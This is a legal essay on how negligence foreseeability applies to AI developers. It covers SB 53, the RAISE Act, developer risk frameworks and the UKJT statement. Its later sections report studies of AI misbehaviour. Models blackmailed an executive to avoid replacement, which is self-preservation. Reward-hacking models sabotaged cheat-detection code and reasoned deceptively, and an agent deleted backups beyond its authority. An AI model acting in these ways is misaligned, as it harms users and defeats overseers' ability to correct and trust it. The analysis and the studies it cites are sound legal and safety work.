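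The firm's lawyer would prefer the description "harm from software". Everybody knows that software does harm, so no claim against a developer would be too remote on this description. The leading cases rule out a description this broad. "Harm from spilled oil" would have covered the fire in *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, and "harm from guns" would make the hunter in the American Restatement's example liable for the child's broken toe. Lord Hoffmann's approach in *Jolley*, the case of the rotten boat, ties the description to the risk that the defendant should have acted on, and a risk this vague gives a developer no reason to take any particular precaution.

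"An agent exceeds its authority and damages data" is much closer to the descriptions courts have accepted, such as "children hurt while meddling with a boat" in *Jolley* and "injury from long exposure to severe cold" in *Bradford*. It also suggests precautions the developer might have taken, such as restricting which files the agent could delete. The firm would probably win on remoteness, because anyone who sells an agent that can delete files should expect it to sometimes delete the wrong ones. But the description still excludes some claims. If the interrupted upgrade had overheated the server and burned down the office, the firm would have to prove separately that fire was foreseeable, which the wharf owners in Sydney failed to do.

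The developer would prefer the description "an agent deletes backups to finish a task". The firm would then win if a tester had seen an agent do this or other companies had reported it, and otherwise lose, as the farm worker with the rat-borne disease did in *Tremain*. The Court of Appeal used a similarly narrow description in *Jolley* before the House of Lords reversed it. Under *Hughes*, the developer's description is probably too detailed. Deleting backups is a variant of deleting the wrong files, and the facts that the files were backups and that the agent was trying to finish its task concern how the loss happened. A judge in Minnesota, where the specific facts must be foreseeable, might be more receptive to the developer's description.

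A claimant may sometimes choose the narrow description. If the firm obtains a test report in which the same model deleted backups to free up space, the developer will have trouble disputing that the report matches the accident, but it could argue at length about what "exceeds its authority" means. The narrow description also suits the breach stage if the proposed precaution is to keep backups where the agent cannot reach them.

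The last possibility is to describe the exact sequence of events, from the full disk and the search for large files to the deleted backups and the upgrade that failed halfway. If the developer had to foresee all of that, every claimant would lose, because nobody could have done so. Courts refused to require such foresight in *Hughes* and *Hart v. Curry*, and the claim in *United Novelty* would have failed if the employer had needed to foresee a burning rat. A lawyer for the developer can still raise the point indirectly by asking an expert witness whether anyone in the industry had predicted these events. The witness would have to say no, and a jury may give that answer more weight than it has in law.

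Of the two middle descriptions that remain, the broader seems right for remoteness in most cases. If the developer was careless, its carelessness was probably letting an agent delete files without a check, and a check is needed because agents might delete things they should not. The words "and damages data" limit the description to one kind of harm, excluding burns, libel and most other things that could go wrong. Without those words, the developer could fairly object that a general-purpose agent has thousands of uses and that nearly everything it does wrong exceeds its authority in some sense.

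### One server or a whole region

If the developer could foresee lost data, it must pay for all of it, even if the drawings turn out to be worth $9 million when the developer might have expected $200,000. *Vacwell* (the exploding ampoules case) and *Smith v Leech Brain* both support that. Now suppose the same agent makes the same mistake on an electricity distributor's server, and 400,000 homes lose power for eleven hours.

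The distributor can recover in full for its own data. The households cannot rely on the distributor's claim, because the Privy Council held in *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* that each claim must be judged separately. Each household must show that the kind of harm it suffered was foreseeable, and in some American states also that the developer should have had people like them in mind. Most of them have lost only time or business, which negligence law often does not compensate. A patient whose breathing machine stopped has suffered a physical injury, but suffocation is a different kind of harm from lost data. Whether suffocation was foreseeable depends on where the developer should have expected its agents to work. A developer that sells agents to utilities can expect a power cut and some of its consequences.

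A larger event causes a different kind of harm when it reaches people or interests that the smaller one did not threaten. Size alone should not make the harm different in kind, although the court in the *Grandcamp* case treated an explosion as different from a fire. A court that accepted "a regional outage" as a separate kind of harm would be treating a difference in extent as a difference in kind.

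AI models add a difficulty that the older cases did not have, because a developer may run the same model for thousands of customers at once. If an update causes 20,000 agents to delete backups on the same night, each customer has an ordinary claim about one server, and no customer has to show that anyone foresaw the total. Together, these claims might bankrupt the developer. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. They would probably do so by denying a duty of care, since remoteness gives them little scope to limit liability.

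The size of the possible harm does matter at breach, where it is the *L* in Learned Hand's formula. Courts using the formula compare the expected loss with the cost of precautions to decide whether the developer was careless, but the expected loss doesn't cap what a careless developer owes. Suppose a reasonable developer would have expected deleted backups to cost its customers $300,000 a year, and one deletion then destroys $2 billion worth of data. If the only effective precaution cost $400,000 a year, leaving it out was reasonable and the developer owes nothing. If it cost $200,000 a year, leaving it out was careless and the developer owes the full $2 billion.

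### Categories that legislators have written down

After an accident, each side describes what the model did in the way that helps its case. A court could avoid some of this by using a description written before the accident, and legislators and developers have written several since 2025.

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three sorts of conduct by the model:

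- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition in its amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislators' earlier bill used a narrower test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The change brought the act closer to negligence law, in which a risk can be foreseeable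 even if it is quite improbable.

The definition combines the kind, extent and manner of harm, which negligence law separates. Death, injury and property damage are kinds of harm, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion concern extent, and the model's conduct is mostly manner. A court in a negligence case could ignore the thresholds, since a theft of $40,000 is the same kind of harm as a theft of $1 billion, and use the conduct as a guide to how much detail to require. The legislators wrote "theft" and "extortion" without saying how a model might commit either, which is about as specific as "an agent exceeds its authority and damages data".

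The comparison with human crimes works less well when a crime depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who moves a customer's money commits theft if they mean to steal it, but makes a mistake if they misread an instruction. A court would have to decide which person the model more closely resembled.

The list also omits criminal damage, so the architecture firm's accident would fit only if deleting the backups was a cyberattack, a term neither act defines, or if the agent had evaded its user's control. Neither obviously describes an agent that used access its user had given it to clear too much disk space. The omission should not help the developer, because the legislators were listing possible catastrophes and had no reason to mention ordinary accidents that any buyer of an agent would worry about.

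Victims cannot sue under either act. In California, only the attorney general can recover the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its act expressly creates no private right of action and lets a large developer argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm. But both legislatures left existing remedies in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence and offer the definition as evidence of what a reasonable developer should have considered.

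The developer has a good textual argument that the definition covers only risks that are already foreseeable, so it cannot prove that any risk is foreseeable. The findings at the start of SB 53 help the victim more, because they record the legislature's concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from both malfunctions and malicious use, including hacking and loss of control, unless companies develop it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". A developer would have trouble persuading a jury that it had never heard of the possibility. Congress may override the state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft Senate bill would do so and impose a federal duty of care on AI companies. Even then, the text of SB 53 would remain evidence of what developers had read.

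### Categories that developers have written down

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, and said it had written the document to match emerging legal requirements, including SB 53 and a European code of practice. The framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of loss of control includes the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably, and repeats the statute's words about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. OpenAI grades models in this category partly by their potential to take "unsanctioned or unauthorized action", a phrase that does describe what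 happened to the architecture firm.

OpenAI also has an older document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that goes beyond what the law requires. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI put several other possibilities into less developed research categories. These included models that conceal their capabilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent their own shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it.

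These documents began as voluntary commitments. A claimant can use them to show what risks the company had considered. They may also help to show breach, since a company that promised a precaution and then omitted it can hardly claim not to have known of it. SB 53 strengthens the argument for breach because a large developer that does not follow its own framework now faces a civil penalty. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to protect people from the sort of harm that occurred. A developer could reply that the California legislature named SB 53 the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and meant it to inform the public.

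### Whether naming a risk means foreseeing it

Suppose a model extorts money from a company's employees, and the developer's own framework mentions extortion. Can the developer still argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable?

Lord Reid's test in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* excludes only far-fetched risks, which suggests that a risk the developer already tracks may be foreseeable. A developer that has written down a risk, set thresholds for it and paid people to test for it evidently did not think it far-fetched. OpenAI's criteria require a tracked risk to be plausible. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly think courts will more readily find deliberate misuse foreseeable because so many companies acknowledge the possibility. The developer also described the risk before anyone was hurt, so it has little basis for complaining that the claimant invented a convenient category afterwards.

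But companies sometimes write down a risk to find out whether it exists. A drug company that monitors trial patients for liver damage has not predicted that its drug causes any. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except for the part on self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. California also required OpenAI to address catastrophic risks as the legislature had defined them, so the company may have mentioned extortion only because the statute does. And "loss of control" is broad enough to cover almost any misbehavior, so a court that treated those words as foresight of everything they cover would again be using a description as broad as "harm from software".

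The weight of the evidence should therefore depend on what the company did about the risk. If it set a threshold, built tests and required safeguards, a court should not let it call the kind of harm far-fetched. If it only listed the risk as a research topic, the listing is some evidence, but the court should look for more. A risk can also move from one group to the other. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold. This meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After that, OpenAI could not call an autonomous cyberattack by Astra speculative on the ground that no model was capable of one, though whether Astra was likely to attempt one unasked is a separate question.

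A developer that cannot deny foreseeability, for instance because it named the risk, can still defend itself by arguing that the risk was small, that the available precautions were expensive or ineffective, and that it took reasonable ones.

Even so, the legal risk may be enough to change what companies write. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, at a time when society depends on them to do both. If every entry on a list of risks can be used as evidence in court, lawyers will shorten the list. The California and New York laws partly counter this by requiring large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about it. But those rules do not cover smaller accidents like the architecture firm's, and they exempt statements made reasonably and in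 good faith.

Constructive knowledge also counters the incentive to stay silent, because a company that leaves a risk off its list gains little if its competitors have published the same risk. A company benefits most from silence when it has discovered a danger nobody else knows about, which is also when other developers most need the warning. A court could reduce the problem by giving little weight to speculation in a company's documents, but it could hardly ignore a danger the company had found. Ramakrishnan concludes that judges cannot remove this incentive by adjusting liability rules, and that government or independent experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating the risks properly.

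## Whether unpredictable behavior can be foreseeable

Developers can also argue that a frontier model learns its behavior instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so perhaps nobody, however careful, can foresee what it will do. This argument does not depend on what anyone wrote down before the accident. Lawyers were making it decades before frontier models existed, and legal scholars still disagree about it.

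### The argument from unpredictability

In its simplest form the argument has three premises:

- Nobody can predict the behavior of a system that learns.
- Nobody can reasonably foresee what nobody can predict.
- Negligence law does not make a developer pay for what it could not reasonably foresee.

If all three are true, the developer of the home agent owes nothing for the fire, and neither does any other developer whose model does something unexpected.

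Curtis Karnow made an early version of the argument in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He expected networks of intelligent programs to interact in ways nobody had designed, and thought courts would struggle to find a proximate cause when such a network did damage. He proposed an insurance scheme that would pay victims regardless of fault. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) discussed an AI-controlled tractor that did some unwanted planting, and warned that as systems move away from conventional code, more of their behavior will be "wholly unforeseeable". Abungu finds the same reasoning in many later writers. One of them, Yavar Bathaee, asked in 2018 how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system's builders could not.

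Another version concerns causation. A superseding cause is an event that comes between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, and is unexpected enough to end the defendant's responsibility. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, gives the example of a railroad that carelessly spilled gasoline in a Kentucky street. In 1910 the court held that the railroad could be liable if a bystander had ignited the gasoline by accident, for instance while lighting a cigar, but not if the bystander had done it on purpose. Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that courts might treat what an AI system learns after its sale as a superseding cause. The developer could then escape liability even if it had been careless.

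### Unpredictable outputs and expected failures

The premise about learning is true if "predict" means naming the exact output. But people often know how frequently something will happen without knowing when. Casinos, for example, profit steadily from dice games even though nobody can predict the next roll.

Suppose the home agent wrongly turns on an appliance once in a million tasks. If it runs in 200,000 houses and does 25 tasks a week in each, it does 5 million tasks a week. Treating the tasks as independent, the probability of at least one such mistake in a given week is

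1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>5,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.993.

The developer cannot predict in which house or on which night a mistake will happen, but it should expect about five a week, which is enough to decide whether to install a lock.

Dogs are a better comparison for AI models than dice, because nobody knows the exact odds of a bite. In *Draper v Hodder* (1972), a pack of terriers ran onto a neighboring property and savaged a small child. Nobody had known any of the dogs to be vicious. Their owner, a breeder, could not have predicted the attack, though he could have prevented it by shutting the gate. The English Court of Appeal held him liable in negligence, because an experienced breeder should have known that terriers are dangerous when they roam in a pack.

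The argument from unpredictability therefore confuses particular outputs with kinds of harm. Its premise about learning concerns outputs, but the law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. Courts have imposed liability for accidents nobody could have predicted, including an exploding lamp and a burning rat. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) rejects the common assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and Abungu reports that Herbosch thinks a developer can be liable whenever a reasonable developer could have foreseen the category of harm.

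The comparison with dice and dogs is limited, because everyone knows the possible results of rolling a die and people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, whereas a model might misbehave in a way nobody had considered. If the harm came from such a danger, the developer could rely on *Doughty*, the case of the erupting cauldron. But it would have to show that the whole class of danger was unknown, and a general statement that neural networks are unpredictable would not show that.

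*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues that AI makes errors unusual enough to leave a "foreseeability gap" in tort law, and proposes basing liability on the reason for each failure. Developers would then have to track the provenance of their workflows. These records would help a court distinguish a careless choice of training data from a failure nobody could have expected, but the victim would still need access to them.

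### Whether learning breaks the causal chain

Kowert thinks the superseding-cause version will also fail, because most American courts now treat an intervening act as an ordinary question of foreseeability. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication lost consciousness and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a worker into a container of boiling liquid, and he caught fire. New York's highest court let a jury decide whether the contractor was liable for failing to secure the site, because the contractor did not need to have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen.

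Kowert also quotes the federal judge Richard Posner, who wrote that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by calling the tiger the superseding cause of the mauling. The zoo had to keep the tiger in because tigers maul people. Similarly, if a developer should have limited what an agent could do because agents sometimes exceed their instructions, it cannot call the agent a superseding cause when the agent exceeds them.

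This reply applies only to conduct that the precaution was meant to guard against. Some American courts also still give extra weight to crimes by third parties. Kowert expects juries to reduce a developer's share of the fault when a human contributed to the accident, but that would help the developer much less than escaping liability altogether.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The fullest English treatment of the question is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, published on July 7, 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, but courts may well consult it because, according to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, courts and practitioners have widely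 cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The taskforce's January 2026 draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that it can produce outputs nobody determined or programmed in advance. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the draft explained autonomy by three features: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning between the two, and limited user control over the output. SCL reports that the final statement also defines AI by its autonomy. The taskforce therefore treated unpredictability as part of the meaning of AI and still concluded that ordinary negligence law could deal with it.

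One reason it gave was that AI is not a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. Another, according to the draft, was that in many cases AI is simply a tool used by whoever controls it, and its autonomy plays no part in causing the harm. The final statement also relied on history, describing English law as having "frequently accommodated novel and disruptive technical developments", in a passage quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026).

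According to the draft, courts would be slow to accept that a model's learning could break the chain of causation, as an extreme natural event sometimes does, partly because policy favors making some legal person pay for the harm. The answer might depend on the model's capabilities and limitations, how autonomous it was, and how closely anyone supervised it. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the final statement compares an autonomous AI to a child. A child's act usually does not break the chain, even if it is deliberate. The comparison works well for causation but less well for foreseeability, because adults have a fair idea of what an unsupervised six-year-old might do, while a developer may be less able to predict what an autonomous AI will do.

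According to Pinsent Masons, the final statement also concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. Karnow expected nearly the reverse. The statement's conclusion makes practical sense because a company that removes the human supervisor removes the person who might have caught the mistake.

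The taskforce expected foundation-model developers to be less exposed to liability in general, but it accepted that they may owe a duty when a foreseeable use foreseeably harms someone. Mandagere explains that if a model has learned behavior its developers did not know about, a court deciding whether they breached their duty will probably examine the data they trained it on and how they tested its outputs. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the model would fail.

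Mandagere's summary also calls a foundation model's output to some degree "unpredictable and hence unforeseeable". Inferring that an output is unforeseeable because it is unpredictable is also the weakest step in the old argument. A surprising manner of failure does not make a familiar kind of harm unforeseeable, though it may help a careful developer show that it did not breach its duty of care.

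### Choices that make a model unpredictable

Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, recommend looking for foreseeable causes outside the model's output. Drawing on system safety theory, they treat an AI hazard as a set of social and technical conditions, including what the system makes possible, where people use it, and how the organizations around it work. In the home-agent example, the conditions would include an agent with control of a stove, a sleeping resident, and no request for confirmation. The developer could have seen all of these before release without guessing that the agent would mistake a recipe for an order.

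This answer is convincing for an agent with dangerous tools, but it is less helpful against the developer of a general model, who may know little about where other companies will use it. Those companies, rather than the developer, may be the ones that could have foreseen the conditions. Fraser and Suzor accept this, since part of their purpose is to work out which participants could have foreseen what.

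Abungu looks for the cause earlier, in the choice to build an opaque model. He relies on work by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about abstraction, the engineering practice of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output. The source of the water is outside the problem only because the engineer chose to leave it out.

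Abungu thinks developers make a similar choice when they build on transformers, the type of neural network behind most current frontier models. They let training find whatever internal rules give the best results, and give up the ability to read those rules. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model learn how to earn it. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and argues that the resulting unpredictability should not excuse developers.

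One objection is that developers have no transparent alternative that can do the same work. Abungu suggests decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks, but concedes that they are often less accurate or harder to scale. The problem is worse than that, because nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can write software or run a household from plain English instructions. Under Learned Hand's formula, the burden of switching to a transparent system would be the loss of most of the product's value. Kowert considered a similar defense, that AI would be relatively useless without its ability to learn, and doubted that it would succeed.

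The objection defeats a claim that the developer should have built a transparent model. But the resident can argue more modestly that the developer, having built an opaque model, should have limited its control over the stove. The lack of a transparent alternative doesn't refute that claim and arguably strengthens it, since a company that can't inspect a model's reasoning has more reason to restrict the model's actions.

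Abungu also considers the reply that developers already spend heavily on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. He dismisses this as a reaction to problems they created. That seems a little unfair, because trying to understand an opaque model is itself a form of care. He is more convincing when he rejects the reply that everyone in the industry builds models this way, since industry practice is no defense in itself.

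Abungu would relax the foreseeability requirement for injured claimants, mainly at the duty stage, but the argument about choice establishes a narrower conclusion. A developer that knowingly gives up the ability to predict its model's behavior has notice that the model will surprise it, so it cannot claim to have relied on the model behaving as intended. But the developer can know that surprises will happen without knowing what kinds of harm they will cause.

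### How surprised researchers have been

Whether experts fail to foresee new misbehavior is partly an empirical question. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people cannot predict harmful AI behavior by instinct, and that those who could foresee it with enough time and resources have the least incentive to try. If this is right, developers may be surprised by misbehavior they could have foreseen if they had tried.

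The best-known surprise came in February 2025, when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on a small set of roughly 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7%.

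The insecure code alone was evidently not enough to produce the effect, because a model trained on the same code behaved normally when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on secure code also behaved normally.

Some of the model's answers could have hurt someone. When a user wrote that they felt bored, the model suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills without explaining the danger, according to Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025).

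Some readers said they would have expected all this. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who thought it fairly straightforward that a model trained to undermine people in one area would do so in others. Evans replied that before publication his team had asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results, without telling them which were real. The researchers had rated the real ones highly surprising.

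The survey would be useful evidence for a developer, but it is poorly documented. Evans later called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and his public descriptions give neither the number of participants nor their ratings. The participants were most surprised by specific details, namely the model's praise of Hitler and its hostility to humans. They might have been much less surprised by the general result that "training on bad examples makes a model worse in other ways". An expert witness who relied on the survey would have trouble answering questions about the missing data or about whether the general result was surprising.

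In November 2025 Anthropic published a study closer to ordinary training, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a reward in training by cheating, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's training process that they knew could be cheated this way. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating, and about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals involved deceptive reasoning. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this other misbehavior.

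*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated both the effect and the remedy in a simple, openly available training environment. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that a model could learn reward hacking when only 1% of its fine-tuning examples contained it, and that later reinforcement learning made the behavior worse and spread it to other tasks. A developer could easily let 1% bad data through by accident.

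Researchers have also reproduced the original effect with other kinds of narrow training. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the rate for a large open model rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial data.

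Other results make the effect look less settled. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reported misaligned answers at rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, about as high as some earlier rates from training on malicious code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A misaligned model seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, but much of that apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single overall rate depends on the judge and the questions, and can hide large changes in particular behaviors.

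A risk does not have to be certain to be foreseeable, though a developer could cite these doubts to argue that the science was too uncertain to act on. The finding that even harmless data can have this effect offers little reassurance to anyone who fine-tunes models.

### Before and after the discovery

Research of this kind can make a previously unforeseeable behavior foreseeable. Suppose a company fine-tuned a model on reckless investment tips in January 2025, tested it only on questions about investing, and released it. The model then told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills, and the user was poisoned. The company could credibly argue that nobody had reason to expect financial training to affect medical advice. A company that did the same thing in December 2026 could not make that argument, because researchers had published the connection by then.

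The change matters mostly for breach. Developers knew before 2025 that chatbots could give dangerous advice, so the poisoning of a user was already a foreseeable kind of harm. The new research gave them a reason to screen data that looked harmful only in one narrow area, and to test a fine-tuned model outside the subject they had trained it on. A claimant would have struggled to justify either of these fairly specific precautions before February 2025.

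Later research has begun to show which training runs are dangerous. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would behave afterward. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more broadly, using over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly. On a test where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%.

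The researchers then built a forecaster that combined four signals:

- how often the failure had appeared in other training runs;
- how strongly the new data pushed toward it;
- how broadly the data pushed toward misbehavior in general;
- how often the model already failed before training.

It got 69.7% right. Given one case with the failure and one without, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time.

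These results fit the distinction between particular outputs and expected failures. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, many of which used deliberately flawed data, so the risk was far from remote even where nobody could say which cases would go wrong. Courts should not yet expect every developer to use this forecaster, because it is new, it predicts answers to multiple-choice questions rather than conduct in the world, and Chen and colleagues think forecasts need to improve before they can reliably guide the choice of training data. But if such tools become cheap and routine, a developer that does not use one may have constructive knowledge of what it would have shown.

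New research can also show that a precaution that once looked sufficient is not. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. With each, a model could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training data. A developer that used one of these remedies in 2025, tested the model with ordinary questions and found no misbehavior might reasonably have thought the problem solved. Since April 2026, it has had reason to test the model with prompts that resemble the bad data.

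## What dangerous-capability evaluations show a developer

Most of what a developer knows about a new model comes from its own tests, so after an accident the claimant's lawyers will ask for the results. How much those results help the claimant depends on the sort of test. Suppose that a model gets into an account it has no permission to use. Before release, the developer might have had any of these warnings:

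- In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers told the model to break into an account on a practice network, and it succeeded.
- In a propensity test, testers gave the model an invented office job, and it broke into an account although nobody had told it to.
- In a trial inside the company, an agent doing real work came to a login page and got past it with an employee's password.

The capability evaluation gave the developer notice that people could use the model to break into accounts. The propensity test gave notice that the model might do so unasked, at least in situations like the invented one. The trial showed that the model had done so in ordinary work, so the developer could hardly call another break-in unforeseeable.

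### Why a capability makes misuse easier to foresee

A harmful act has to be both attempted and successful, so the number of successes to expect is roughly

number of users × chance that a user's session leads to an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

A capability evaluation measures only how likely an attempt is to succeed. For misuse, the developer already has a fair idea of how likely an attempt is, because people have long broken into accounts. If a model has 50 million users and one in a million would like to use it to break into accounts, about 50 people may try. An evaluation showing that the model can do this gives the developer the other estimate it needs to forecast the misuse.

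Unprompted misbehavior requires the model itself to attempt harm, and its ability to cause harm is weak evidence that it will. A developer that releases a capable model to the public has more reason to expect misuse, because the release makes that ability available to people who may want to cause harm.

Apollo, an organization that tests models for deception, instructed OpenAI's o3 model to sabotage another AI system, for example by corrupting its training data. According to The Decoder, Apollo concluded that o3 could carry out harmful goals that somebody gave it but did not pursue such goals on its own. The result put OpenAI on notice that a user might use o3 for sabotage, but gave it much less reason to expect that o3 would sabotage anything unasked.

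A capability result still matters even when nobody asked for the harm. It prevents the developer from arguing that the model could not have caused the harm, and it increases the gravity of the injury in Learned Hand's formula. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act similarly places a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" category because of what the model can do, whatever use the developer intended. A developer whose model is in that category knows that the model needs watching, but cannot tell from the category alone which kind of harm to expect.

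### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of whether models would act against the companies using them, a behavior it called agentic misalignment. It put 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an agent that reads all the email at a fictional company and can send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, Anthropic instructed Alex to serve American interests. Alex then read emails showing that the company was abandoning that goal and that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex with another model the same day. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

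Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but most did at least some of the time. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The rates were much lower for GPT-4o (15%), Claude Haiku 3.5 (10%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed him only after the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, and then did so 12% of the time.

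The researchers also varied the conditions, and no model misbehaved when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's. Either the threat or the conflict alone could produce misbehavior. Direct orders against such behavior often failed to prevent it.

Newer models from some developers misbehave much less often. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. When other researchers tried similar scenarios on newer models, five from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, misbehaved in at most 1% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 still blackmailed in 94%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed but leaked secrets in 49% of runs, which a developer that tested it only for blackmail would have missed.

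The improvement helps claimants as well as users. If some developers have almost eliminated blackmail in these tests, a developer whose model still blackmails people will have trouble arguing that it could not have reduced the risk.

### Whether a contrived test gives notice

A developer facing a real blackmail claim would object that Anthropic had built its scenario to get this result. The emails implied that employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic did this so that the models would have to choose between blackmail and failure. It also reported that models preferred ethical methods when they had any, that the exact scenarios were unlikely to occur in reality, and that it knew of no real case. Another scenario, in which models could let an executive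 die, was even more artificial, and Anthropic called it "extremely contrived" (quoted in Dataconomy, 2025).

Crash tests are contrived too. A car maker that drives a car into a concrete block learns how badly a crash would injure the driver, but has to find out elsewhere how often people crash. Similarly, the chance that an agent blackmails somebody in a given session is

chance that such a situation arises × chance of blackmail once it has arisen,

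and Anthropic measured only the chance of blackmail once the situation had arisen.

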